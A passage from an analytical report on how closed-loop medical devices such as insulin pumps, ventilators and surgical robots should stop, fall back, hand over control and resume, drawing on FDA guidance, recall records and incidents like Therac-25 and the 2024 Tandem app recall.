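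A continuous ketone sensor could shorten it. *Preventing Diabetic Ketoacidosis with Continuous Ketone Monitoring* (2025) describes a man whose pump tube had slipped out of the skin. An alarm at 1.0 mmol/L prompted him to replace the tube and take extra insulin. His ketones still climbed above 3.1 mmol/L before they fell, but he had no symptoms and did not need to go to hospital. This is a single case, and such sensors were not yet generally available when *Continuous ketone monitoring for people with diabetes* (2026) set out expert recommendations in January 2026.

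### Who can replace the insulin

In principle, pump users can easily replace the pump by injecting insulin with a pen. The British guideline advises them to keep pens for emergencies, since a new pump may take up to 24 hours to arrive. In the German study, however, only 7 of 25 adolescents on pumps, and 14 of 46 caregivers, said they would switch to a pen or syringe when ketones were high. A manufacturer therefore probably can't assume that its users will do so.

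Restarting creates another hazard. Rust and Cossen (2024) note in *Updating ketone action plan for automated insulin delivery pumps* that the algorithms cannot account for insulin injected during a pump failure. If the user switches automatic control back on too soon, the algorithm may add insulin to a dose that is still working, and glucose may fall too low.

Low glucose can also occur when only the automatic control stops. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, a pooled analysis of randomised trials, reports two adults who had severe low glucose an hour after a lost wireless connection interrupted the system. The algorithm had already suspended insulin because it predicted low glucose. Other causes probably contributed, as one participant had been more active than usual that day and the other had accidentally delivered extra insulin while changing the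 infusion set. Both recovered fully. A manufacturer that considered only the danger of too little insulin would miss this hazard.

Hospitals have trained staff and intravenous insulin, so stopping a pump there can be the safer choice. *Diabetes and technology* recommends removing the pump from critically unwell patients and starting an intravenous infusion immediately. For other inpatients, *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (September 2026) recommends keeping automated delivery on and switching to injections only if there is a reason to stop using the devices.

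### Ventilators and intravenous drugs

A ventilator leaves far less time. The FDA's examples of closed-loop devices include ventilators that adjust the oxygen supply or air pressure in response to the patient's blood oxygen level. If only the automatic adjustment stops, the machine may be able to fall back to fixed settings. A stable patient might be safe on those settings for hours, while one whose lungs are failing might need a change within minutes. But if the ventilator stops moving air, a patient who cannot breathe unaided runs dangerously short of oxygen within minutes.

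Suppose harm begins three minutes after a ventilator stops. In an intensive care unit, an alarm might sound after 10 seconds, a nurse might reach the bed and recognise the problem in another 40, and connecting a hand-squeezed breathing bag might take 30. The total is 80 seconds, so the time condition holds. At home at night, the alarm might take 15 seconds, and the carer might need 60 to wake and reach the patient, 45 to understand the problem and 90 to find and connect the bag. That makes three and a half minutes, which is too long. The same ventilator would pass in intensive care and fail at home, so a manufacturer has to repeat the analysis for every setting where it expects people to use the device. Hanging the bag on the bed might save the carer a minute, which would be enough for the ventilator to pass at home.

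Infusion pumps can have the opposite problem, because their alarms can be slow. *Infusion pump pressure sensing alarms* (Doesburg, 2021) reports that conventional pumps can take up to two hours to signal a blocked line at flow rates of 1 millilitre an hour or less. Some of these lines carry drugs that maintain blood pressure and wear off within minutes. A separate blood pressure monitor would usually alert staff much sooner, so the analysis has to cover the other equipment around the patient as well as the pump.

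### How sure to be before stopping

The time condition shows whether people could cope with a stop. An overseer who suspects a fault also needs to know how strong the suspicion must be to justify a stop.

Let p be the probability that the system is faulty, C the harm of continuing with a fault, and S the harm of stopping. If the overseer lets the system run, the expected harm is p × C, because harm occurs only if there is a fault. Stopping costs S either way. The overseer should therefore stop when p × C is greater than S, or in other words when

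p > S/C.

If C is 10, raising S from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 10 to 40 percent, so the overseer needs much stronger evidence before stopping. If S equals C, the threshold is 100 percent and stopping never reduces the expected harm.

The rule depends on several simplifying assumptions. Both harms have to be on one scale, so somebody must decide how many hours of high glucose are as bad as one seizure from low glucose. The rule treats continuing with a sound system as harmless. It also assumes that the overseer knows p, cares only about the average outcome, and must stop or continue at once, with no chance to check first.

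The rule also assumes that stopping does the same harm whether or not there is a fault, which is often untrue. If a pump has been giving too much insulin, the patient can do without more for a while, so stopping it does less harm than stopping a pump that is working properly. Let S₁ be the harm of stopping a system that is working properly and S₂ the harm of stopping a faulty one. The threshold is then S₁/(C + S₁ − S₂). With C = 10, S₁ = 4 and S₂ = 1, the threshold falls from 40 percent to about 31 percent.

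S also grows the longer the stop lasts. Pausing an insulin pump for twenty minutes while the user checks a doubtful sensor reading does almost no harm, but leaving it off overnight could put the user in hospital. A weak suspicion may therefore justify a short pause, provided the user remembers to restart the pump.

Nobody can do this arithmetic beside a patient who is getting worse, but it is useful to the people who design alarms and write instructions, because the probability of a fault after an alarm is often lower than they expect. Suppose a fault is present on one day in a thousand, and a daily check detects 90 percent of faults but also gives a false alarm on 2 percent of fault-free days. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is only about 4 percent. If the threshold for stopping is 10 percent, the instructions should tell the user to check the device before stopping it.

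### Interrupted operations with surgical robots

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed reports made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. The data are old and describe machines that surgeons controlled from a console rather than AI. They are still useful here because they record what surgical teams did when a machine stopped partway through an operation.

American surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic procedures in that period, and the review found 10,624 reports of adverse events. In 1,104 of them, the problem interrupted the procedure. Teams restarted the robot in 334 cases, switched to a non-robotic technique in 780 and postponed the procedure in 270, sometimes doing more than one of these.

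The robot's own safety mechanisms caused many of the interruptions. In 536 reports of system errors, these mechanisms had detected a problem that the robot could not correct itself, so the team had to restart it or finish the operation without it. Of these reports, 23 recorded an injury and one a death. Another 1,078 reports involved unintended operation of the instruments, such as uncontrolled movements, which a stop is supposed to prevent. Of these, 52 recorded an injury and two a death. About 4.5 percent of the system error reports and 5 percent of the unintended operation reports involved an injury or death.

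Using these percentages as S and C would be a mistake, because the categories overlap and an injury in a report about a system error did not necessarily result from the interruption. Many events also went unreported, so the reports are better evidence of what kinds of interruption happen than of how often they happen. In studies from individual hospitals, equipment failure forced a change of technique in an average of 0.9 percent of procedures, about twenty times the rate that the FDA reports imply.

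One heart or chest operation shows how the decision to change technique can take too long. An electronic component failed, and the robot raised an error that a restart could not clear. Everyone knew at once that the robot had failed and a substitute technique existed, but the surgeon carried on by moving the camera by hand instead of switching. The operation became very long, the patient lost the carbon dioxide that keeps the operating space open, and an injury followed. Alemzadeh and colleagues listed inadequate training for such errors among the causes.

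The harm of stopping depends heavily on timing. In 1,019 cases the team found the malfunction before the procedure began, and only 22 of those led to a postponement or a change of technique. Stopping a robot before the first incision mainly causes delay, but stopping it while the surgeon is repairing a heart valve is far more dangerous, so a manufacturer should analyse each stage of the operation separately.

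Newer evidence is narrower. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, examined 521 reports to the FDA from 2017 to 2021 about robots used in hip replacement. Of the 546 events they identified, 304 (55.7 percent) were hardware failures during surgery. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review from July 2026, adds gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020, in which instruments and accessories failed more often than the robot itself. For robotic surgery as a whole, it still relies on the 2000–2013 figures as the most comprehensive available. These sources show that equipment still fails during operations, but not whether interruptions have become safer.

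### A halted queue of scans

Software that sorts scans by urgency does not treat anyone, so stopping it looks harmless. The danger comes from partial results that look complete.

In a hypothetical hospital, software checks incoming head scans for signs of bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. Thirty scans are waiting, and the radiologist needs six minutes for each. The software checks the first eighteen and flags two, then halts before reaching the twenty-seventh, which shows a bleed.

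If the software had kept running, it would have flagged this scan too, and the radiologist would have opened it third, after 12 minutes. Instead, the radiologist reads the two flagged scans and then takes the rest in order of arrival, reaching the bleed after 156 minutes. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, because a scan that the software did not analyze looks the same as one in which it detected nothing urgent: neither has a flag.

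If the hospital had never bought the software, the patient might have waited just as long, provided the department read scans in order of arrival. But technicians may have phoned the radiologist about worrying scans before the department had the software. If they gave up those calls because the software sorted the list, a stop leaves the patient with neither safeguard and worse off than before the hospital bought the software.

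The time condition fails here because nobody notices the stop. This is easy to fix. The list should mark each scan as flagged, checked without a flag or not yet checked, and alert staff when checking stops. The radiologist could then read the twelve unchecked scans first, or ask the referring doctors which patients are most urgent. With these changes S becomes small, so staff can stop the software on a modest suspicion that it is missing bleeds. The same changes also help if the software crashes.

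### Devices that seem too dangerous to stop

SVDGV and the health organisations behind the 2023 joint statement warned that interrupting a medical system could endanger patients, which is true of insulin pumps and ventilators. One reply is that a system that can't be stopped safely may be too dangerous to deploy without a substitute.

The reply is persuasive because devices stop whether or not they have a stop button. Tubes slip out, wireless connections drop and robots halt when they detect a fault. In 2024 a faulty phone app from the pump maker Tandem drained pump batteries until some pumps shut down. Leaving out the button prevents only deliberate stops, which are usually the safest because somebody can prepare for them. The patient still needs a backup for the other stops, and that backup would also make the button safer to use.

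A substitute also makes a stop worth using. If insulin pens and clear instructions reduce S from 4 to 1 while C stays at 10, the user can stop the device at a 10 percent suspicion of a fault instead of 40 percent. Without a substitute, S may approach C, and the stop button is then of little use even if it works perfectly.

Some patients with a failing heart depend on an implanted pump that no bedside equipment can replace for long. Refusing the pump because a stop could be fatal would leave the disease untreated, which may be worse. The right comparison is between the device, including its interruptions, and the best treatment available without it. The case for deployment depends on making an interruption very unlikely, for example with a second battery, and on the patient understanding the risk.

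That exception does not cover a device whose manufacturer could supply a substitute but would rather not pay for one, or a hospital that has cut the staff who could take over. The substitute must also work in practice. The FDA warns that people lose skills when a device regularly makes their decisions for them, so a substitute that worked at installation may not work three years later. An anaesthetist who has hardly adjusted a dose by hand in that time may need much longer to take over than the original analysis assumed.

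## Choosing the state the system stops in and handing over control

A stopped device stays in whatever state its designer chose until somebody takes over the patient's care. The choice is easy for a radiotherapy machine, because switching off the beam ends the danger and the patient can usually finish the treatment another day. For a pump delivering a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, "off" may be the most dangerous state, so the designer has to find another.

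### What the device can do with the treatment

A closed-loop device that loses automatic control can hold its last setting. This avoids a sudden change and suits a ventilated patient whose oxygen needs have been steady for hours. Holding is dangerous when the last setting was a correction meant to be brief, or when the sensor gave false readings before it failed. For example, a kinked line can make a patient's blood pressure look low, so the controller gives the maximum dose of a drug to raise it. If the monitor then disconnects, the device keeps giving the maximum dose.

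The device can instead return to a rate that a clinician or the patient entered in advance. The advantage is that a person has considered this rate and the manufacturer can test how patients do on it. The rate becomes dangerous if the patient's condition has changed since it was entered. For example, an insulin rate that suits a patient when healthy is too low during an infection.

Reducing the dose gradually helps with drugs that are harmful in excess but dangerous to withdraw suddenly, as blood pressure drugs often are. If nobody comes to take over, however, the patient still ends up without the drug.

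The system should suspend delivery when the treatment itself is endangering the patient. For example, an opioid infusion should stop if the patient is hardly breathing. But suspension harms patients who still need the drug, some sooner than others.

The last option is manual control, in which the device delivers whatever a person sets. But the designer still has to decide what the device delivers before that person arrives.

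The type of fault limits which state the system can stop in. A pump that has lost its sensor can still deliver the drug at any rate, but one with a broken motor can only sound an alarm. The device also has to detect the fault. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of systems that control blood pressure with drugs, lists synchronised timestamps and reliable acknowledgement of messages among the requirements for safe integration. Without a timestamp, a controller could treat a ten-minute-old blood pressure reading as current and keep adjusting the drug instead of entering a fallback mode.

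The system may need to enter a different state after a deliberate stop than after a fault. A nurse who stops an infusion because the patient is getting too much does not want the pump to hold its last rate. If the nurse distrusts only the automatic adjustment, holding that rate for a few minutes may be right.

### An insulin pump that loses its sensor

In a hypothetical case, an insulin algorithm has raised delivery to 3.0 units an hour, against a preset of 0.8, when the link to the glucose sensor fails. Nobody responds for four hours. Holding the last rate delivers 12 units in that time, returning to the preset delivers 3.2, and suspension delivers none.

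Which of these is safest depends on how much insulin the person needs during those hours, and the device can no longer measure that. Consider three people who were all receiving 3.0 units an hour:

- Ana has an infection and goes on needing 3.0 units an hour, or 12 in total.
- Ben ate a large meal. The algorithm has dealt with it, and his need is back to 0.8 units an hour, or 3.2 in total.
- Carla's sensor read falsely high before the link failed. She has already had too much insulin and needs no more for four hours.

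The table compares what each fallback delivers with what each person needs. It also includes two compromises: half the preset rate, and a half-hour hold followed by the preset.

| Fallback | Units delivered | Ana (needs 12) | Ben (needs 3.2) | Carla (needs 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 3.0 an hour | 12.0 | Correct | 8.8 too much | 12.0 too much |
| Preset 0.8 an hour | 3.2 | 8.8 too little | Correct | 3.2 too much |
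| Half the preset | 1.6 | 10.4 too little | 1.6 too little | 1.6 too much |
| Suspend | 0 | 12.0 too little | 3.2 too little | Correct |
| Hold for 30 minutes, then preset | 4.3 | 7.7 too little | 1.1 too much | 4.3 too much |

Holding could kill Ben or Carla. If one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, Ben's extra 8.8 units would be enough to lower his by about 350 mg/dL once they had taken full effect, and nobody's glucose is high enough to fall that far. The preset harms Ana, whose glucose and ketones rise while she gets about a quarter of the insulin she needs. Suspension protects Carla, but it is worse for Ana than the preset and also gives Ben too little insulin.

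The preset is the best default of the three main options. Its largest error is Ana's shortage, which usually takes hours to become dangerous, so an alarm has a fair chance of bringing help in time, whereas an overdose can make a sleeping person unconscious sooner. The preset still gives Carla 3.2 units she should not have, so it is acceptable only with an alarm that prompts the user to do a finger-prick glucose test.

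Wireless links often drop out briefly, and a short hold prevents the erratic dosing that would result if the pump changed its rate each time. But the half-hour hold gives Carla 1.1 units more than the preset alone, so a careful designer would allow it only if the last readings before the failure looked plausible.

The pump still has its delivery record after it loses the sensor. If it had been running at 3.0 units an hour for two hours, it had delivered 6 units, 4.4 more than the preset would have, and much of that insulin would still be working. A fallback that accounted for the surplus could start below the preset. That would help Carla but hurt Ana, so using the delivery record does not remove the dilemma.

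### What the FDA and the IEC ask of manufacturers

The main technical standard for these devices is IEC 60601-1-10, part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's series *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). The FDA's September 2023 guidance refers manufacturers to the standard's clause on fallback modes and adds further recommendations. The agency defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. This definition doesn't cover stops made by a person, so a manufacturer that follows it closely could design a good response to a lost sensor without considering what the device should do when a nurse presses the stop button.

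The FDA says a device in a fallback mode should not hinder the user from safely taking over. In the agency's example, which resembles the insulin case, a sensor disconnects and the device notifies the user while it continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level. The FDA does not recommend this response for every device and notes that a response that is safe for one patient group or setting may be unsafe for another.

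The guidance also covers limits on what a device may deliver, such as a maximum rate, a maximum rate of change, and a maximum total that includes drug the body has not yet responded to. For example, a device that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should not deliver less than 21 percent oxygen, the share in ordinary air. It makes sense to keep these limits during a fallback, when nothing is measuring the patient's response.

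Some devices control two bodily variables, and the FDA asks manufacturers to work out how the two affect each other. One of its examples is a device that manages both blood pressure and the depth of anaesthesia. Anaesthetic drugs can lower blood pressure, so if the blood pressure control fell back to a fixed dose while the anaesthesia control kept giving more anaesthetic, pressure could drop with nothing to correct it. A fault in one control may therefore be a reason to restrict the other.

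The IEC standard requires a device to display and log the target, the controller's current output, the measured variable and any other patient measurement that the controller uses. The FDA suggests logging mode changes, clinicians' interventions and everything the user enters, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure.

The FDA also wants users to be able to see which mode the device is in and when it changes, so that they don't mistake one mode for another. If a nurse believes a pump is still adjusting a drug when it has fallen back to a fixed rate, nobody is controlling the patient's blood pressure. An alert that the manufacturer relies on to control a risk counts as an alarm and needs to be evaluated as one, and a small grey icon that reads "manual" would probably fail that evaluation.

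#### The gap on machine learning

The FDA says its guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning. It advises manufacturers to consult it on the design and testing of such algorithms before applying for authorisation. In the application, it asks them to describe the model and its training, how they divided the data between training and testing, and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. None of this concerns the state in which a learned controller should stop. The IEC standard expressly covers neural networks, but lists them alongside older kinds of controller.

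The gap matters little for the fallback. Neither a disconnected sensor nor a fixed preset is affected by whether the system was using a neural network or a simple formula. Manufacturers have good reason to keep the fallback free of machine learning, so that they can test it thoroughly and it does not share the main controller's weaknesses.

Detecting the need for a fallback is harder. A learned controller can set a bad dose for an unusual patient while the sensor, pump and wireless link all work perfectly, so no component fault triggers the fallback. A separate, simple check could still catch some of a neural network's mistakes, without access to its reasoning, by detecting a warning sign in the FDA's guidance, which is delivery that stays at its maximum for longer than expected without bringing the patient to the target. It would miss a controller that held the patient steadily at the wrong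 level because of a false reading.

### Partial stops and stops that end by themselves

Some devices already stop part of a treatment or stop it for a limited time. On 3 February 2026 the FDA cleared an updated version of Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose technology, software for insulin pumps. According to the clearance documents, republished by the consulting firm Innolitics, the software suspends insulin when the sensor's glucose reading falls below a threshold or when it predicts that the reading will. The suspension lasts between 30 minutes and two hours. Delivery resumes automatically when glucose meets set criteria or the two hours are up, and the user can resume it at any time.

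The minimum suspension time prevents the system from switching insulin on and off every few minutes when a reading hovers around the threshold. The maximum is needed because a sensor that wrongly read low all night could otherwise leave the user with no insulin until morning. At a preset rate of 0.8 units an hour, a two-hour suspension withholds only 1.6 units. But with a maximum, insulin may resume while glucose is still low, so a user who sleeps through the alarms is not fully protected.

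This function works only in the pump's manual mode, in which the user sets the insulin rates. In automatic mode, a separate Medtronic algorithm adjusts delivery every five minutes towards a glucose target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. A user who expects to need less insulin, perhaps because of exercise, can set a temporary target of 150 mg/dL for up to 24 hours. This is a gentler intervention than any stop because the algorithm keeps adjusting delivery, but towards the higher target.

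Under the IEC standard, a device that stops an infusion when a patient's breathing slows is a closed-loop controller only if it also restarts the infusion in response to the patient's measurements. Automatic resumption therefore brings a device such as Medtronic's under the standard's design and testing requirements. The distinction is sensible because letting software restart a drug adds a risk of overdose.

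An older example is the magnet clinicians use with implanted defibrillators. These devices deliver a shock when they detect a dangerously fast heart rhythm, and many also act as pacemakers, which stimulate a heart that beats too slowly. Holding a magnet over the chest typically suspends the detection of fast rhythms and the shocks that would follow, while pacing continues. Surgical teams use it because electrical cutting tools can produce signals that the defibrillator misclassifies as a dangerous rhythm. Emergency staff use it when a faulty lead causes repeated shocks in a conscious patient.

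The magnet is a good stop control because it needs no password or special equipment, it stops the harmful shocks but leaves the pacing the patient may depend on, and removing it normally restores the shocks. Its main danger is that the device won't treat a real cardiac arrest while the magnet is in place, so staff keep an external defibrillator beside the patient. The magnet can also slip. Some models respond differently to a magnet or ignore it, so staff need to know which device the patient has.

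### Intervening without shutting down

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) proposes making temporary interruption a general requirement for AI systems. Schmidt and Herrmann introduced the idea in 2017. In their sense, an intervention changes an automated process for a limited time or a single case. The system stays active in the background and can resume at once when the person ends the intervention or a set time runs out.

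Herrmann contrasts this with the emergency stop, which shuts a system down and requires a restart that may be slow and awkward. People avoid an emergency stop because it is disruptive, so they let a doubtful process run or find an unofficial way around it. For example, a truck's automatic braking system may brake unnecessarily when cars cut in from a slip road, and some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the braking for a preset time, then restore it and signal that it was back on.

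The proposal sorts interventions by the mental effort they require. A pause is the simplest, and more demanding kinds include taking detailed control for a while, temporarily changing a threshold, and changing several connected processes at once. Medtronic's temporary glucose target is close to changing a threshold, since the user changes a setting and the pump keeps running. Herrmann also wants interfaces to show everyone affected that an intervention is in force and when it will end. On a ward, that would include a nurse whose shift starts during the intervention.

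Frequent interventions suggest that the system needs a permanent change. If movement disturbs an infusion controller's sensor, so nurses pause the controller every time they turn a patient, the manufacturer should fix how the controller handles movement.

Herrmann's examples come from cars, warehouses, industrial maintenance and smart homes, and the chapter includes no medical trial. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has built a complete interface of this kind, which makes the idea hard to test. The comparison with the emergency stop is therefore based on reasoning and familiar cases such as the truck.

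In medicine, the choice between a temporary intervention and a lasting stop should depend on what the overseer doubts. A nurse who trusts the controller but knows that the next ten minutes will be unusual needs an intervention, and automatic resumption protects the patient if the nurse is called away. If the nurse suspects the controller itself, the stop needs to last, because any fault in the algorithm will still be there if the controller resumes by itself after ten minutes, and the nurse may have left the room. A closed-loop device should offer both controls, with labels that clearly distinguish them. Having both would also fit Article 14 of the AI Act, which mentions intervening in a system's operation as well as halting it in a safe state.

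### Handing over to someone who has not been watching

A nurse who adjusts a drug by hand every few minutes learns how the patient responds to it. When a controller makes the adjustments, the nurse can go for hours without learning this and then suddenly need to know it. The FDA calls this loss of situational awareness, which it defines as reduced awareness of the patient's or the technology's state because a device has taken over decisions and actions. It distinguishes this from complacency, in which people check a device less often because they don't expect it to fail.

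Lack of situation awareness is among the leading causes of adverse events in medicine and elsewhere, according to *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses*, an observational study of nurses using closed-loop ventilation. Inexperienced and experienced nurses differed in their visual behaviour, so a manufacturer that designs a handover screen with only senior nurses may get a misleading impression of how well it works.

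The FDA recommends that a device falling back from automatic control show the reason for the change, the current mode, how much drug it has delivered, the history of the patient's vital signs and how to fix the problem. In the insulin example, a parent who wakes at two in the morning to a message that automatic mode is off may guess that the child has had too little insulin and give more. A better message would show that the sensor link failed at 1:40, that the pump had delivered 6 units in the previous two hours and is now giving 0.8 an hour, and that the parent should test the child's glucose before giving any insulin. The parent would then have reason to suspect that the child has had too much insulin.

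Warning the clinician early is better still. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* discusses systems that give intravenous fluid to patients who have lost blood. If the patient does not respond to the fluid as expected, the system should alert the clinician to take over, "in much the same way" as a well-designed autopilot alerts a pilot. This alert can come while the system is still working, which gives the clinician time to look for the cause.

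The autopilot comparison also shows how a handover can fail. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable and the crew received an alert, but they were startled and did not understand what was happening. One pilot's control inputs put the aircraft into a stall, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, which the French accident investigators named in their 2012 report as one of the factors behind the crash.

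A system can hand over control in stages rather than all at once. The vasopressor review describes human supervision as a scale, from systems that only advise, through systems that need a clinician to confirm each change, to highly autonomous controllers with an emergency override. A blood pressure controller that detected that its sensor might be unreliable could move one step down this scale and propose doses for a nurse to confirm. The nurse could then relearn how the patient responds before having to choose doses unaided. This works only if the proposed doses are still useful, so it does not suit a system that has lost its sensor altogether.

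Training can prepare people for the surprise. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience automation failures, missed alerts and their own complacency in practice sessions. Human factors tests, in which users try to respond to simulated failures, can show whether the training and the screen work.

### Stopping first and calling afterwards

When a device detects a fault, it can call a person and keep running as before until they decide, or it can enter its fallback mode and then call. Entering fallback mode first is usually safer. Suppose the parent in the insulin example needs 45 minutes to wake up and respond. A pump that holds 3.0 units an hour delivers 2.25 units in that time, while one that has already returned to its preset delivers 0.6 units. The lower dose is safer for the child and gives the parent more time to think.

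People are also unreliable at stopping machines, as the passers-by in Perez's escalator case were. They can get tired or fear blame for a false alarm, and nobody can watch a pump all night, whereas a device can check its sensor every few minutes.

The main argument against automatic stops is that devices sometimes stop when they shouldn't. A sensitive fault detector interrupts treatment for trivial reasons, and each interruption exposes the patient to the hazards of the fallback mode. Surgical robots have often stopped themselves partway through operations, sometimes leaving the team to finish without them. A manufacturer should therefore set the detector's sensitivity according to how harmful the fallback is. Some unnecessary stops are acceptable in an insulin pump that falls back to a well-chosen preset, but very few are acceptable in a robot that would leave a surgeon without instruments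 during chest surgery.

Automatic stops cannot replace the overseer's control, because a device stops itself only for faults its designers anticipated. Carla's pump detected the lost link but not the false readings that came before it. A person who noticed her shaking and sweating could have stopped the insulin while every indicator on the pump still looked normal.

### Resuming treatment

Restarting a device can be more dangerous than stopping it. The best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It ran ordinary software, not AI. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, which killed several of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in an investigation published in 1993.

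The Therac-25 had two kinds of stop. After a fault that the software classed as serious, it suspended treatment, and the operator had to reset the machine. After a lesser fault, it only paused, and the operator could continue by pressing P for "proceed". Pauses were common and usually harmless, so pressing P became a habit.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, corrected a typing mistake while setting up a radiation treatment. The correction was so quick that it triggered a software error, and the machine fired a beam many times stronger than the doctor had prescribed. It then paused, displaying "Malfunction 54" and indicating that the patient had received far too little radiation. The operator pressed P, and the machine fired again. The patient died from the overdose five months later.

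The pause turned the beam off, but the operator had to decide whether to resume using a cryptic message and a false dose reading, with no independent measurement to check them against. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the year before, a machine had paused five times during one treatment, each time indicating that it had given no dose. Five pauses in a row are much stronger evidence of a fault than one, but the same key cleared each of the first four, and the machine required a reset only after the fifth.

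Before a closed-loop device resumes automatic control, it needs information about the patient and the device, as well as confirmation that the original fault has gone. The FDA recommends that manufacturers specify the required information as entrance criteria. The device should also prompt the user to enter any treatment given while automatic control was off. Suppose Ana injects 4 units of insulin with a pen while her pump delivers 3.2 at the preset rate. If she restarts automatic mode without entering the injection, the algorithm counts only 3.2 of the 7.2 units she has received. Some current algorithms cannot account for injected insulin at all, so with those it is safer to leave automatic mode off until most of the injection has worn off.

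How easily a system should resume depends on the harm of staying stopped. The Therac-25 accidents are a reason to make resuming difficult, while the truck drivers who forget their brakes are a reason to make it automatic. A radiotherapy patient loses little by waiting while a physicist checks the machine, so an unexplained pause should lead to a full stop and an independent measurement of the dose. An insulin user who forgets to restart a pump may be in hospital by the next day, so the pump should resume some insulin delivery automatically.

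A system can also resume in two steps. After a suspension for low glucose, a pump can automatically return to its preset rate, which does not depend on the sensor. Automatic adjustment would resume only after the sensor had given several plausible readings or the user had confirmed one with a finger-prick test. A blood pressure controller could continue at a fixed dose until a nurse had compared the monitor with an arm cuff. If the controller falls back again soon after restarting, it should stay in fallback until someone finds the cause, because the nurse then has good reason to doubt the controller as well as the sensor.

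## Putting alarms and stop controls on a phone

A nurse who restarts an infusion uses the pump's screen and buttons, but many people with diabetes use an app on their phone that displays their glucose, sounds alarms and in some systems controls the pump. A phone has a screen, a loudspeaker and a vibration motor, so it can carry both an alarm and a stop control, although SVDGV's objection might suggest that the hardware is an obstacle to oversight. The weakness is that the medical manufacturer controls little of the phone.

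### What the manufacturer does not control

An alarm app has to keep working while its user sleeps or does something else on the phone, and Apple does not guarantee this. According to Apple's *Core Bluetooth Background Processing for iOS Apps*, an app that uses Bluetooth in the background "can't run forever". The iPhone's operating system (iOS) may close it to free memory, and the app then loses its connections. iOS can relaunch the app for Bluetooth activity, but Apple's technical note *TN3115* says that some user actions, including swiping the app closed, prevent this. According to a reply in the developer forum thread *BLE Broadcast Cannot Relaunch User-Force-Quit App via AccessorySetupKit (iOS 26+)*, an app generally stays closed after being swiped away, although since iOS 26 there is an exception for apps authorised through a newer Apple tool. Many people swipe apps closed out of habit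 and may not realise that this can switch off a glucose alarm.

Android phones save power with a feature called Doze. According to Android's documentation, Doze begins when the phone lies still and unplugged with its screen off. It blocks network access and delays apps' scheduled alarms, though an alarm clock still works. Users can exempt an app from some of these limits, but according to Android's guide for developers, its regular alarms still do not fire. Users can also restrict an app, sometimes at the phone's suggestion. Android does not let a restricted app run alarms or use the network in the background at all. The phone might well suggest restricting a glucose app that exchanges data every few minutes.

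Muting a phone can also silence an alarm. On an iPhone, a "critical alert" plays even when the phone is muted or in Do Not Disturb mode, but an app needs Apple's approval to send one, according to Apple's *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel.critical*. Users can also turn off critical alerts for any app, according to MacRumors' *How to Enable and Disable Critical Alerts in iOS 12*. In *I can't understand Apple's Critical Alert policy*, Han writes that Apple refused to let Han's medication reminder app send them, although Apple's Health app uses them for the same purpose. This is one developer's account, and Apple has a reason to limit the feature, because people would soon turn it off if shopping apps could wake them.

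The manufacturer of a dedicated device chooses the speaker, battery and software, and can test the same combination that the patient will carry. Phones differ in too many ways, including their language settings, for a manufacturer to test every combination. The pump maker Tandem recalled a pump and app in Israel because they had trouble pairing when the phone was set to a right-to-left language, according to a list in Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026).

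### The Tandem recall of 2024

In early 2024 another Tandem app stopped some patients' insulin, even though no part of the app delivered it. The company's t:slim X2 pump has its own screen. The t:connect app repeats the pump's information on a phone and, on some phones, can also start or stop a bolus, which is a single larger dose, usually for a meal. Tandem released version 2.7 for iPhones on 12 February. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* gives this sequence:

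1. The app crashed.
2. iOS automatically relaunched it.
3. The cycle repeated intermittently and caused excessive Bluetooth communication.
4. The Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery.
5. The pump shut down sooner than its user expected, and insulin delivery stopped.

The recall covered 85,863 installations of the app. By 15 April 2024, the FDA had received 224 reports of injury and none of death. That is about one injury report for every 380 installations, but people do not report every injury, and some may have installed the app without using it much.

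On 26 March Tandem asked customers to install version 2.7.1, make sure the pump was almost fully charged before going to sleep, and carry backup supplies. In August Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) announced that some customers' pumps were still shutting down early after the update. It counted 107 confirmed adverse events and two hospitalisations. The total is lower than the FDA's earlier figure, probably because Tandem counted only confirmed high blood sugar and events that required medical intervention.

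Version 2.8.2 followed on 20 August. On 9 October, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024), Tandem asked users to delete the app, reinstall the same version and pair it with the pump again. A user who followed every instruction therefore had to make three corrections in a little over six months.

Relaunching a crashed app normally protects the user, because a closed app cannot sound an alarm. In this case, relaunching led to repeated crashes. Tandem could not change how iOS relaunches apps, but it did control the pump. It had rightly kept insulin delivery on the pump, but had left the app able to drain the pump's battery. If the pump had stopped communicating with the phone once the pump's battery fell to a set reserve, it could have delivered insulin for longer. The phone could then no longer have monitored the pump, so the pump would have had to sound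 the low-battery alarm itself.

### Missed alerts and monthly checks

On 5 February 2025 the FDA (2025) warned people who use glucose sensors, insulin pumps and automated insulin delivery that their phones might not be delivering critical alerts. Some phones were in Do Not Disturb or focus mode, lacked the right notification permissions, or had put an app into "deep sleep" after a period without use. Wireless earphones and car audio could change the volume or block alerts. The phone might also have updated to an operating system version that the medical app did not support.

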